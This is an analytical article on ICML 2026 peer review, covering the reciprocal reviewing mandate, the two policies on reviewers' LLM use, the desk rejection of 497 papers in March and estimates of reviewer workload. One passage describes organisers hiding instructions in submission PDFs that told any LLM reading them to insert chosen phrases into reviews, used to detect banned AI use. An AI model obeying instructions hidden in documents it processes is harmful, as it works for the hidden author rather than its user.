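# Mandatory reviewing, reviewer workload and AI use at ICML 2026

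## Peer review at ICML and the March 2026 rejections

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Researchers submit full papers, other researchers judge them, and ICML publishes the ones it accepts. The 43rd edition, in 2026, received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors. ICML accepted 6,552 of the papers, or 26.6%, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an experiment and a survey run at the conference with its organisers.

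ICML needs thousands of people to review so many papers, and it gets some of them by requiring authors to review other authors' work. In March 2026 it rejected 497 papers because the authors reviewing in return for them had agreed not to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but had used them anyway.

### Conference papers as final publications

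In computer science, a conference paper is usually the final publication of a piece of work, whereas in many other sciences a conference talk comes before a journal article. Computer science conferences review full papers rather than abstracts, and researchers often rank them as highly as journals or higher, as Kim and colleagues explain.

ICML's rules for 2026 treat a conference paper as a full publication. ICML asked for eight pages of main text plus appendices of any length, and refused work already published or under review elsewhere. Accepted papers appeared in an ongoing series, the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. Authors no longer had to attend, and papers whose authors stayed home were published in the same proceedings and were eligible for the same awards. ICML also counts conference and journal papers equally when deciding who is qualified to review. A reviewer needs two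 peer-reviewed papers as a primary author, and the suggested venues include the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and conferences such as NeurIPS, another large machine learning meeting.

Acceptance matters for careers too. Fortune (2026) described researchers whose papers earn a live presentation at NeurIPS as "among the field's elite". An author whose paper ICML rejects in March loses a publication and has to wait for another venue's deadline to resubmit.

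### Who judges a paper

ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs. Reviewers do the close reading. ICML asked each reviewer to summarise the paper, assess its strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions and give a score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). After the authors replied, the reviewer had to justify a final recommendation in writing.

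Each area chair oversees the reviewers of a set of papers, averaging about fourteen papers in 2026. ICML told area chairs to check that each paper had four qualified reviewers, and to make sure that at least three good reviews arrived, recruiting emergency reviewers if someone failed to deliver. The area chair then leads the discussion and writes a meta-review giving the reasons for accepting or rejecting the paper. According to ICML, each senior area chair works with about seven area chairs and tries to keep their standards consistent, focusing on borderline papers and cases where an area chair wants to overrule the reviewers. The program chairs run the process and make the final decisions. Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names.

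ICML's program chairs recruit some reviewers in advance, and area chairs invite others late on to fill gaps. Others are reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors named on a submission to review other papers in return. ICML also requires anyone with four or more submissions to review, and these two duties make up its reviewing mandate. The program chairs defend the mandate as fair. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write that authors should "give back to the community" for the reviews they receive.

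ICML enforces mandatory reviewing through desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper on grounds of rules or eligibility, whatever the reviewers think of it. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, they can desk-reject a single paper for exceeding the page limit or revealing who wrote it. They may also desk-reject every submission of an author who neglects reviewing duties, and they counted a breach of the LLM policy as neglect.

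### The 2026 cycle

Authors registered abstracts by 23 January 2026 and uploaded full papers by 28 January. Around the same time, reviewers bid on the submissions they felt able to judge, and by 11 February the organisers and area chairs had assigned the papers to reviewers. Reviewers then had four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March, to read their assigned papers and write their reviews.

During the emergency period from 13 to 23 March, area chairs chased missing reviews and looked for substitute reviewers. ICML announced the rejections during this period, on 18 March. Authors could respond to their reviews from 24 March to 7 April. Area chairs had to submit their meta-reviews by 13 April, senior area chairs and program chairs finished their discussions by 24 April, and authors learned the decisions on 30 April. The conference took place in Seoul from 6 to 11 July, with tutorials on 6 July,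 the main programme from 7 to 9 July and workshops on 10 and 11 July.

### Policy A and Policy B

In 2025, ICML had one rule for all reviewers, which "strictly prohibited" using generative AI for reviewing. They could not write reviews with it or paste any part of a submission or review into it.

For 2026 the program chairs replaced the single rule on LLM use in reviewing with two. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) recount in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that some senior researchers told them total bans were unrealistic, while others warned of the harm done when reviewers hand the job to an LLM. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered a small survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a looser rule. The chairs concluded that any single policy would alienate a large part of the field.

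Policy A, the conservative rule, banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing. ICML made an exception only for inadvertent use within ordinary tools such as web search and spell checkers.

Policy B, the permissive rule, let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper but not to judge it. They could upload the submission, ask about an unfamiliar concept, look for related work and have the model polish a review they had already written. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, to list strengths and weaknesses, to suggest points, questions or an outline for the review, or to write the review itself. The LLM also had to be "privacy-compliant", which roughly meant that its provider did not train on users' data and limited how long it kept them, a definition ICML conceded was an oversimplification. Under both policies, reviewers had to read the whole main text of each paper and were responsible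 for everything in their reviews.

These rules applied to reviewers. Authors could use LLMs in their research and writing, provided they took responsibility for the result. The rules for area chairs are less clear. ICML's written instructions forbade them to use generative AI in any part of their work, but Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance on this.

Both authors and reviewers influenced which policy a reviewer worked under. Authors could demand Policy A for their paper, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. A small separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, used Policy A throughout. Of the 16,824 main-track reviewers ICML asked beforehand, 2,726 preferred Policy A, 5,711 preferred Policy B and 8,387 would accept either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, stresses that nobody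 who strongly preferred Policy B ended up under Policy A.

Reviewers under Policy A had agreed to its ban on AI use, but some had agreed more willingly than others. About 63% of reviewers worked under Policy A, far more than had asked for it, so most of them had said they would accept either policy. ICML also required any reviewer with a paper that required Policy A to be willing to follow it, so some reviewers may have accepted the ban mainly because a co-author wanted it for their joint paper. Their promise was still binding. Each reviewer saw the assigned policy on screen while working, and the review form required reviewers to state that they had fully complied, with a warning that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own submissions.

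### The rejections of 18 March

On 18 March 2026 ICML announced that it had desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers for those submissions had used LLMs in violation of Policy A. The organisers detected this by hiding instructions in the PDFs for any LLM reading a paper to include two chosen phrases in the review. They deleted the offending reviews but took no action against Policy B reviewers, even when their reviews contained the same phrases. Agarwal and colleagues said the penalty was needed to protect trust within the field, and that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the intentions behind them.

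ICML's ban on AI use applied only to Policy A reviewers. The rejected papers were about 2% of submissions, and the 398 reviewers were about 0.5% of authors. Short news accounts were less precise, and Semafor reported that ICML bans AI use in reviewing and that about 2% of authors were caught. ICML rejected each paper because of what one person did while reviewing somebody else's work, not because of anything in the paper, so co-authors who had reviewed nothing also lost their papers.

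The penalty also made work for others. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, which now served no purpose. For other papers, area chairs had to replace deleted reviews within days, and the organisers warned that reviewers whose own papers had just been rejected might stop responding. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* reports that one of the rejected papers was in the batch its author handled.

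### What would show that compulsion or workload was the cause

One explanation for AI use in ICML reviewing is that the conference forces people to review and gives them too many papers, so it should expect them to pass the work to AI. Su and Su, who help run the conference, describe part of this pressure in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, where they write that submissions have grown exponentially while the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly. Atito, a critic of hidden prompts, told The Transmitter that reviewers take too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

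The explanation combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the mandate brought in unwilling reviewers, that the volume of submissions overloaded reviewers, and that unwillingness or overload led them to use AI.

Being required to review does not prove that a reviewer was unwilling, since many of those ICML required to review might have volunteered anyway. Good evidence would compare required reviewers with volunteers on how late and how careful their reviews were, and on how often they broke the AI rules. The 497 rejections do not provide that comparison, because ICML tied the penalty to the paper on which a reviewer was named. Only reciprocal reviewers could lose a paper this way, even if volunteers had broken the rules just as often. The organisers flagged another 108 reviewers who were not reciprocal reviewers on any active submission. Turning these counts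 into rates would require knowing how many reviewers of each kind worked under Policy A.

Showing that reviewers are overloaded requires data on the number of reviews per person, and perhaps also on how well the papers fit each reviewer's expertise, since an unfamiliar paper takes longer to judge. Growth in submissions is not enough, because the mandate adds reviewers as submissions grow, so a conference can double in size without increasing each person's workload. The complaint about overload is in some tension with the complaint about compulsion, because if ICML excused everyone who would rather not review, the remaining reviewers would have more to do.

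The link to AI use is the hardest to establish. Reluctant, overworked reviewers may still write their reviews without an LLM, even if carelessly, and willing reviewers with time to spare may use one to tidy up their English, which Policy A also prohibited. To attribute the violations to workload, one would want to see more AI use among heavily loaded reviewers than among similar reviewers with lighter loads. ICML 2026 made this comparison difficult because it aimed to give everyone five or six papers and refused requests for fewer. Comparing years is not much better. Submissions nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, but LLMs also improved enormously, and reviewers might have adopted them at any workload.

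In the survey by Kim and colleagues, respondents who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful AI use often mentioned heavy workloads and lack of time, along with uncertainty about which uses were acceptable. These first-hand explanations are relevant evidence, but workload is also the most obvious excuse, and anonymity only partly removes the temptation to use it.

Organisers could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly gave some reviewers fewer papers, or randomly excused some authors from the duty to review, and then measured AI use in both groups. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues instead randomised which AI policy applied to some of the papers and reviewers. Their comparison can show how a change of policy affected reviews, but they did not vary the duty to review or the number of papers per reviewer.

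## What the reviewing mandate requires and the incentives it creates

There is no experiment on mandatory reviewing, so the argument that it led to AI use has to start from incentives. The argument depends on what the rules required of authors and what authors stood to gain or lose by reviewing well, badly or not at all.

### The rules for 2026

Under ICML's 2026 rules, an author could be named as reciprocal reviewer for at most two papers. Authors with four or more submissions had to review even if they weren't named for any paper, and the program chairs could lower that threshold to three if they ran short of qualified reviewers. ICML exempted position papers from reciprocal reviewing.

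A reviewer needed two papers as a primary author and research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student. ICML let authors decide what "primary author" meant, because customs differ between subfields. It strongly encouraged first-time reviewers to find a mentor, such as a research advisor, but did not require it.

A paper needed no reciprocal reviewer if none of its authors qualified. It was also exempt if every qualified author was already the reciprocal reviewer for two other papers or was serving as an area chair, senior area chair or organiser. People in those roles did not have to review under the four-paper rule either. ICML listed no exemption for lack of time.

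Authors named their reciprocal reviewer when they registered the abstract. For a limited time afterwards, they could use a correction form to change the name or claim an exemption. Nominees had until 29 January to register. ICML removed those who turned out not to qualify but did not penalise groups that had named them in good faith, so an author who read "primary author" strictly may have been able to avoid reviewing without penalty. An author who registered and then turned out not to be required to review stayed in the pool unless they wrote to the program chairs. Some reviewers were therefore not required to review but had not quite volunteered either, which complicates any comparison between required and volunteer reviewers.

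### From invitations to a mandate

ICML came to compulsory reviewing fairly late. The NeurIPS 2016 organisers had already asked submitters to name at least one author per paper who was willing to review (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020, *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*). In 2020 ICML still relied on invitations and a public call. Its program chairs invited about 68% of the 3,012 reviewers in the main pool, and the other 32% volunteered. ICML's 2023 and 2024 calls for papers did not oblige authors to review.

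The mandate began with the 2025 conference. Lacoste-Julien (2024), one of that year's program chairs, announced the *ICML 2025 Call for Papers* on 20 December 2024, about five weeks before the abstract deadline. ICML marked the reviewing requirement as new, and revised the call twice in January to explain how authors could comply and when a paper was exempt. According to ICML's FAQ that year, the requirement applied regardless of an author's seniority, place in the author list or job in industry.

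The program chairs tightened the rules for 2026. A qualified author could now serve as the reciprocal reviewer for at most two papers, whereas 2025 had no limit. The chairs also added the fallback threshold of three papers and made explicit that a negligent reviewer could lose submissions even if no paper had named that person as its reciprocal reviewer.

### A worked example

Suppose a professor is an author on six submissions. A postdoc co-authored papers 1, 2 and 3, and an experienced doctoral student co-authored papers 4 and 5. Paper 6 is by the professor and a first-year student who has published nothing. The four-paper rule requires the professor to review. The group could name the postdoc on papers 1 and 2, the doctoral student on papers 4 and 5, and the professor on papers 3 and 6.

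The group therefore supplies three reviewers, who would write 15 to 18 reviews at ICML's intended load of five or six papers each. Its own six papers would need 24 reviews if each had four reviewers. The cap triples the number of reviewers the group must supply, because under the 2025 rules it could have named the professor on all six papers and supplied only that one reviewer, who had to serve anyway.

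If the professor were an area chair, the group would supply only two reviewers. Paper 6 would be exempt because it has no other qualified author, and paper 3 would be exempt because the postdoc would already stand for two other papers. If the professor were the only qualified author in the group, the professor would stand for two papers and the other four would be exempt.

So the mandate does little to discourage submissions. A second paper adds no reviewing duty if its authors can name someone who is already reviewing. A third may oblige another member of the group to review five or six papers, but once the group runs out of qualified authors, further papers add none. The mandate does least to discourage submissions from groups with the fewest experienced members, whose papers may well need the most reviewing.

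The four-paper rule applies mostly to senior people. *Position* (Zhong, 2026), which argues for a system of reviewing credits, reproduces submission counts for ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference. The fiftieth most prolific first author had three submissions, so fewer than fifty people had four or more first-author papers. The hundredth most prolific last author had eight, and the last author in machine learning is usually the supervisor. Zhong suspects that limits based on how many papers an author has mainly lead teams to drop minor contributors from the author list, but concedes there is no direct evidence of this.

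### Penalties and rewards

Under the written rule, a reviewer who neglects the job can have every paper they submitted rejected. ICML counts breaking the AI policy, missing deadlines without prior arrangement, failing to communicate promptly and writing low-quality reviews as neglect. It also records the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may give those names to other conferences or journals that ask.

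In March 2026 Agarwal and colleagues used only part of this power, rejecting a paper only if its own designated reciprocal reviewer had broken Policy A. In the worked example, the written rule would have allowed ICML to reject all six papers for a breach by the professor, but the March penalty would have covered only papers 3 and 6. For a breach by the postdoc, the written rule would have allowed ICML to reject three papers, and the March penalty would have covered two.

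The 398 reciprocal reviewers who broke Policy A lost 497 papers. If each was the named reviewer for one or two papers, as the cap required, 299 of them lost one paper and 99 lost two. An author who reviewed only because of the four-paper rule, and was not the named reviewer for any paper, lost no papers. The organisers removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had failed the test, but removal was hardly a punishment for someone who had not wanted to review.

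The narrow version was easier on co-authors, but it made the size of the penalty depend on an administrative detail. Of two people who had done the same thing, one could lose two papers and the other none, depending on whose name a colleague had entered on a form in January.

The main reward is free registration for the top 25% of reviewers, which Agarwal and colleagues announced before the cycle began. ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025) described the larger number of free places as a way to encourage high-quality reviewing. ICML also asked area chairs to rate the reviewers on their papers, which gave the organisers some idea of who had made an effort. But free registration is worth less to authors who no longer need to attend, and because reviewers are anonymous, a careful review does little for the reviewer's reputation.

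ICML thus rewards the best quarter of reviewers and punishes a small number of flagrant cases. Reviewers who expect to fall between these groups have little at stake. Zhong similarly argues that desk rejection is so severe that organisers can use it only for extreme and provable failures. A reviewer who meets the deadline but complains that every paper "needs more experiments" will probably not be punished.

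### Reciprocity and the choice of AI policy

Under the two-policy system, the program chairs needed enough people willing to review under Policy A, which banned AI use. Agarwal and colleagues solved this by extending the mandate's logic, so that anyone whose paper required Policy A also had to accept it as a reviewer. In the worked example, if paper 6 had required Policy A, the professor would have had to accept the ban for all of their reviewing.

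The chairs hoped that this would improve compliance, and they reported that all respondents to their survey of past reviewers considered it fair. They also had little alternative, because too few reviewers preferred Policy A. Authors demanded it for 7,041 papers, which needed about 28,000 reviews at four per paper, but the 2,726 reviewers who preferred it could have written only about 16,000 at six each.

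Only 16.2% of the reviewers ICML asked preferred Policy A, but about 63% ended up under it. Kim and colleagues give counts that can be used to work out how the 8,387 reviewers who would accept either policy were assigned.

Each reviewer followed one policy for every assigned paper, so a single paper restricted to Policy A put a reviewer's whole batch under the ban. Of the 8,387 reviewers who would accept either policy, 6,467 had at least one such paper. ICML assigned the remaining 1,920 at random, 1,008 to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. In all, 7,475 of the 8,387, or 89%, worked under the ban.

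| Group of reviewers | Under Policy A | Under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred Policy A | 2,726 | 0 |
| Would accept either | 7,475 | 912 |
| Preferred Policy B | 0 | 5,711 |
| Invited late by area chairs | 486 | 0 |
| Position-paper track, where AI was banned | 576 | 0 |
| Total | 11,263 | 6,623 |

About a quarter of the reviewers under the ban (Policy A) had asked for it. Another two-thirds had said they would accept it, and ICML did not ask the late invitees for their preference. ICML's written policy also allowed the organisers to assign Policy A to reviewers who preferred Policy B, but they did not need to.

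Before the cycle, Agarwal and colleagues expected enforcement of Policy A to be less adversarial than under earlier bans, since reviewers would largely be opting in. But a reviewer who ticked "either" has expressed no commitment to the stricter policy, and might easily stop following it in a busy week.

### What a reviewer gains from effort, from AI and from refusing

Take the postdoc from the example, now with five papers to review under Policy A and four weeks to do it.

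Once the correction form has closed, a reviewer who fails to deliver reviews puts papers 1 and 2 at risk, and paper 3 as well under the written rule. The co-authors, one of whom is the postdoc's boss, would lose those papers too. A volunteer with no submissions can drop out with only some embarrassment.

Careful reviewing takes a lot of time and mostly benefits other people. The authors get useful comments and the conference gets a sounder decision. The postdoc may learn something, may enjoy it, and has some chance of free registration.

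A reviewer who writes a quick review with an LLM avoids the penalty for refusing and most of the work. The review may also be hard to tell from a good one. LLMs make it easy to produce reviews that read coherently but have little substance, according to *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026). Before LLMs, a reviewer doing the minimum would probably have written a few vague sentences, and an area chair would have noticed. A long review now takes little effort, and Kim and colleagues found that area chairs at ICML 2026 tended to give longer reviews higher ratings.

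For a reviewer who thinks only of personal advantage, the quick AI review is the better choice when

S > G + p × L

where S is the value of the time saved, G is whatever the reviewer would have gained from doing the job properly, p is the chance that ICML detects the AI use, and L is the loss if it does. Suppose that p is one in ten and that two papers are at stake, each with the average 26.6% chance of acceptance. The expected loss, p × L, is then about 0.05 of an accepted paper. If the professor risked all six papers under the written rule, it would be about 0.16. Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere, so even these figures overstate the damage, although they leave out the shame of explaining it to one's co-authors.

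Reviewers did not know p or L in advance. The detection method was public for almost the whole reviewing period and easy to evade, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged, so a well-informed reviewer could have brought p close to zero. A reviewer who had never heard of the method might have assumed that p was already zero. The risk of detection would have done little to deter either of them. But many reviewers are conscientious, and for them G is large enough that they would follow the rules anyway.

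The duty to review has two opposing effects on this calculation. It penalizes refusal, so it brings in people who would otherwise have declined, often because they are short of time or uninterested. For them S is high and G is low, so they should be more tempted than volunteers to use AI. But reciprocal reviewers also have a paper at stake, which a volunteer may not have, so L is higher for them and they should be more cautious.

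The theory does not settle which effect is larger, so it does not clearly predict whether mandatory reviewing increases AI use. It does suggest that AI use should be most common among reluctant reviewers who think they will not be caught, but that prediction would need to be checked against evidence.

In the March figures, reciprocal reviewers made up 398 of the 506 people caught, or 79%, but their share of the main-track pool is uncertain. If every main-track paper had named someone, the cap would have required at least 11,959 reciprocal reviewers, or 69% of the pool. Exemptions would lower that figure, and nominees who stood for only one paper would raise it. Reciprocal reviewers may therefore have been caught about as often as other reviewers, or somewhat more or less often.

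Weak reviewing may also attract more submissions, which could weaken reviewing further. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) sets out a game-theoretic model in which authors and reviewers each respond rationally to their own rewards and still settle into habits that harm research. In the model, κ represents how reviewers' incentive to make an effort changes as more papers arrive, and β represents how the rewards for research change with the method of evaluation. Together they determine whether making papers easier to write weakens the reviewing meant to screen them. Su and Su describe a similar cycle at AI conferences, in which noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope that some will be scored generously by chance. If the model is right, a mandate that adds reviewers but doesn't get them to make an effort could increase the number of submissions it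 was meant to handle. Whether it does depends on the size of κ, which has to be estimated from data.

### Fair exchange or reluctant labour

The organisers' case for the mandate begins with fairness. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* points out that publishing brings jobs and promotion while reviewing brings almost nothing, so every author has a reason to submit papers for others to review without reviewing any themselves. The mandate requires the people who create the reviewing work to help do it.

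The mandate also has a practical justification, since ICML had roughly six times as many reviewers in 2026 as in 2020 and program chairs cannot hand-pick 17,886 people. Penalties have a similar justification. Organisers of ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference, wrote that earlier conferences had come to accept an unofficial grace period for late reviews, and that some reviewers had ignored repeated reminders and delivered nothing. Requiring people to review can also reduce each person's workload. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), any qualified author could be required to review for language-processing conferences, and the organisers expected this to reduce the average load.

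Zhong, by contrast, calls fully compulsory reviewing "a slow-acting poison". Some authors contributed only a specialised part to a paper and are poor judges of general machine learning work. Others know they have no time this month but cannot say so. Zhong expects such reviewers to do the minimum needed to protect their own papers, and suspects that this behaviour explains much of the unhappiness with peer review in the field.

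This objection applies to ICML only in part. Zhong's main example is EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference where every eligible author had to be available to review. ICML asks for one author per paper, so a group can usually choose its most willing or most suitable member, unless the four-paper rule or the cap removes the choice. But the group may choose whoever is least able to refuse, which in many groups means a doctoral student. Zhong also accepts that reviewing would collapse if everyone could opt out freely. Zhong's account of how reluctant reviewers behave is plausible but not based on measurement.

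At NeurIPS 2016, 1,176 of the 3,242 reviewers came in through their own submissions, as author nominees, and 70% of these nominees were doctoral students. An analysis that Stelmakh and colleagues summarise found no significant difference between nominees and invited reviewers in the scores they gave or in how far they agreed with one another, except that nominees were slightly harsher on clarity. This is mildly reassuring, but the analysis covered only scores, not the text of the reviews, and a careless reviewer can easily give an ordinary-looking score. NeurIPS had also asked for willing authors, so the nominees were not obviously reluctant.

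Stelmakh and colleagues tested the effect of inexperience more directly at ICML 2020. They invited master's and junior doctoral students, mostly from five American universities, to write a trial review of one paper. Of the 134 who submitted a review, they chose the 52 whose reviews the judges rated highest, added them to the ICML pool and gave them a senior researcher to consult. The students did better than the main pool on most measures. About 92% completed at least one review on time, compared with 81% of the other reviewers. Their reviews averaged 4,759 characters, compared with 2,858, and area chairs rated them 2.26 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.08.

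Inexperienced reviewers, then, don't necessarily write bad reviews. But the students had volunteered and passed a test, and they had help and extra reminders throughout. ICML's mandate includes none of this for first-time reviewers, only advice to find a mentor. The experiment cannot separate the effect of willingness from the effects of selection and support, so it is unclear how the same students would have performed if they had been required to review. Both sets of results also predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether reluctant reviewers use AI more often than willing ones.

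## Submission growth and the load on each reviewer

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. The effect on each reviewer's workload depends on how many reviewers ICML added over the same period and how many reviews it sought for each paper.

### Submissions, authors and reviewers since 2023

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), a study of how authors rank their own papers, reports that the 2023 submissions had 18,535 authors but doesn't give the number of reviewers. ICML published the numbers of reviewers and area chairs for 2024 and 2025 in fact sheets. A forum post, CSPaper's *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, quotes an ICML email that put 2025 submissions at 12,107, excluding desk rejections, up 28% from 2024. The post lists 9,473 submissions for 2024, whereas Paper Copilot's *icml statistics* lists 9,653.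 The lower figure is probably right, since the higher one would make the rise only 25%.

ICML (2026) and Kim and colleagues both give 24,661 submissions for 2026. Kim and colleagues divide them into 23,918 main-track papers and 743 position papers, and count 17,310 of the 17,886 reviewers as main-track reviewers. *Rejoinder* (2026), whose authors include a program chair of ICML 2023, gives 26,600 valid submissions, possibly a count from an earlier stage. Totals can fall substantially before review. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI-26, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions and had 22,977 left to review after removing those that broke its rules.

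| Year | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,538 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2024 | 9,473 | 7,474 | 492 | 1.27 | 19.3 |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 10,943 | 1,161 | 1.11 | 10.4 |
| 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1,728 | 1.38 | 14.3 |

In 2025, the first year of the reviewing mandate, the number of reviewers rose by 46% and submissions by 28%. The mandate probably helped, but ICML must also have been recruiting harder in general, because it more than doubled its area chairs that year and they did not come from the mandate. In 2026, submissions roughly doubled but the number of reviewers rose by only 63%, even though ICML had tightened the mandate.

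### Reviews per person

Main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews in 2026, or 3.8 per paper and 5.2 per reviewer. The average per reviewer includes the 486 people whom area chairs invited late. If each of them wrote one review, the other reviewers averaged 5.4. Either way, the load was within ICML's target of five or six papers.

The number of reviews in 2024 and 2025 is uncertain, so the load per reviewer can only be estimated as a range. If each paper received three reviews, reviewers wrote an average of 3.8 each in 2024 and 3.3 in 2025. If each paper received four, they wrote 5.1 and 4.4. In both cases the load fell in 2025, when reviewing became mandatory, then rose in 2026 to above its 2024 level, slightly if papers received four reviews in 2024 and substantially if they received three.

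Conference lists of reviewers can include people who write no reviews. ICLR's fact sheet for 2026 listed 21,674 reviewers, while its account of the review process counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. ICML's list for 2025 may have had the same problem. It included 10,943 people, and ICML was aiming for about five papers per reviewer. If everyone on the list had written five reviews, papers would have received an average of 4.5 each, which is probably more than they did. If a sixth of the people on the list wrote nothing, as at ICLR, the others averaged between 4.0 and 5.3 reviews each.

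So the average load may have risen by more than half between 2025 and 2026, or not at all. The total amount of reviewing certainly rose, to about twice its 2025 level or more. Over the past few years the total has grown several times over, but the load on each reviewer has not. ICML's load was still heavy compared with similar conferences. People who reviewed for ICLR 2026 averaged 4.2 reviews, a fifth fewer than at ICML.

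At two other conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, the number of reviewers grew faster than submissions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that from 2024 to 2025, ICLR's submissions rose by 60% and its number of reviewers doubled, while NeurIPS had 38% more submissions and 50% more reviewers. Both conferences added area chairs more slowly than submissions grew.

These figures seem to conflict with the common complaint, repeated in *Rejoinder*, that the supply of reviewers cannot keep up. However, *Rejoinder* specifies "qualified reviewers", and a headcount doesn't show how many of the newcomers were good at the job. The complaint is better understood as being about expertise than numbers, at least until 2026, when the number of reviewers at ICML also failed to keep up.

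### Why a mandate limits the average load

A little algebra shows how a conference can keep growing without burying its reviewers. Suppose that it receives N papers and wants r reviews of each, so that it needs rN reviews in all. V people would review without any requirement, and under a mandate each paper brings in a further a reviewers on average. The pool then contains V + aN people, and the average reviewing load is

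load = rN / (V + aN)

Without a mandate, a is zero and the load is rN/V, so doubling the number of papers doubles each volunteer's work. With a mandate, the reviewer pool grows with submissions. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N gives r / (V/N + a). As N grows, V/N shrinks towards zero, so the load rises more and more slowly and approaches r/a without reaching it.

ICML lets one person be the nominated reviewer for at most two papers. If every paper nominates a reviewer and every nominee serves for two papers, then a is one half. With r at 3.8, the load levels off at 7.6 reviews per person as submissions grow. Under the same assumptions, the mandate supplied 11,959 of the 17,310 main-track reviewers in 2026, so V is about 5,350. The table keeps V, r and a at these values and changes only the number of submissions.

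| Submissions | Reviews per person with the mandate | Reviews per person without it | Share of reviewers supplied by the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 36% |
| 12,000 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 53% |
| 24,000 | 5.3 | 17.0 | 69% |
| 48,000 | 6.2 | 34.1 | 82% |

Doubling submissions from 24,000 to 48,000 adds only about one review to the average load. But all the additional reviewers come from the mandate, so mandated reviewers' share of the pool rises from 69% to 82%. If reluctant reviewers are more careless or more inclined to use AI, reviewing could get worse even though the average load hardly changes.

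Even with a limit of 7.6, the average load could exceed six, the top of ICML's target range. It would pass six at about 40,000 submissions, or at about 32,000 if ICML managed to get four reviews for every paper.

Few people would agree to write the 17 reviews shown in the column without a mandate, so a conference in that position would recruit more widely or settle for fewer reviews per paper. The column also overstates the load because some nominees would have reviewed anyway. ICML found 7,474 reviewers in 2024 without obliging anyone. If that many would still have served in 2026, the mandate added at most 9,836 people to the main track, or 0.41 per paper. Without the mandate, each reviewer would have had about 12 reviews, and the limit with it would be 9.2 rather than 7.6.

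The true value of a is uncertain. The reciprocal reviewers ICML penalised in March covered only 1.25 papers each on average. If all nominees had covered that few and every paper had named someone, ICML would have had more than 19,000 nominees, more than its whole main-track pool. So either many papers were exempt or the penalised reviewers covered fewer papers than the average nominee.

Requiring authors with four or more submissions to review also adds some reviewers, but probably not many. In 2023, only 508 authors (2.7%) had five or more submissions, and these authors are often already area chairs or nominated reviewers.

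### What the average leaves out

ICML gave reviewers about four weeks in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The average reviewer in 2026 had 5.2 papers and so had to finish one every five or six days, usually alongside a full-time job or a doctorate.

The discussions that follow have become more crowded. In 2024 reviewers spent a week discussing papers with the authors and then a week discussing them with the area chair. In 2026 these two periods overlapped from 31 March to 7 April. ICML also allowed authors a reply and a follow-up, each up to 5,000 characters long. A reviewer with five papers might therefore have had 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words, to read before writing any responses.

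Many of the same people also review for other conferences. ICLR 2026 released its decisions before ICML's deadline in late January, so someone who did an average share for both would have written more than nine reviews between the start of ICLR's reviewing and mid-March. Neither conference's totals show how many people did this. Verma notes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, and a mandate at each conference will keep requiring reviews from those who publish most.

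Five papers close to a reviewer's own work also take much less effort to review than five unfamiliar ones. ICML reviewers bid for papers from a list that software sorts by how well each submission matches their expertise. In 2026, some reviewers' lists were full of papers far outside their field. ICML said these reviewers had probably replaced other reciprocal reviewers after the software computed the match scores. It said it would recompute the scores after the full-paper deadline, which was five days before bidding closed.

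The two-policy system may have made matching even harder, since papers that required Policy A could not go to reviewers who preferred Policy B. Still, reviewers' confidence in their own assessments averaged about 3.6 out of 5, between "fairly confident" and "confident", so bad matches were probably not the norm, although reviewers can misjudge how well they understood a paper.

When a review is missing, someone else has to write one. Four reviews for each main-track paper would have come to 95,672, and ICML was about 4,850 short of that, or one missing review for every five papers. Withdrawn and desk-rejected papers may account for some of the gap. In 2025 more than 99% of papers had at least three reviews by the time authors could respond, which left up to 120 papers with fewer. ICML looked for emergency reviewers and promised that the organisers would step in where necessary. Emergency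 reviewers have days rather than weeks to write a review, and may already have finished a normal batch.

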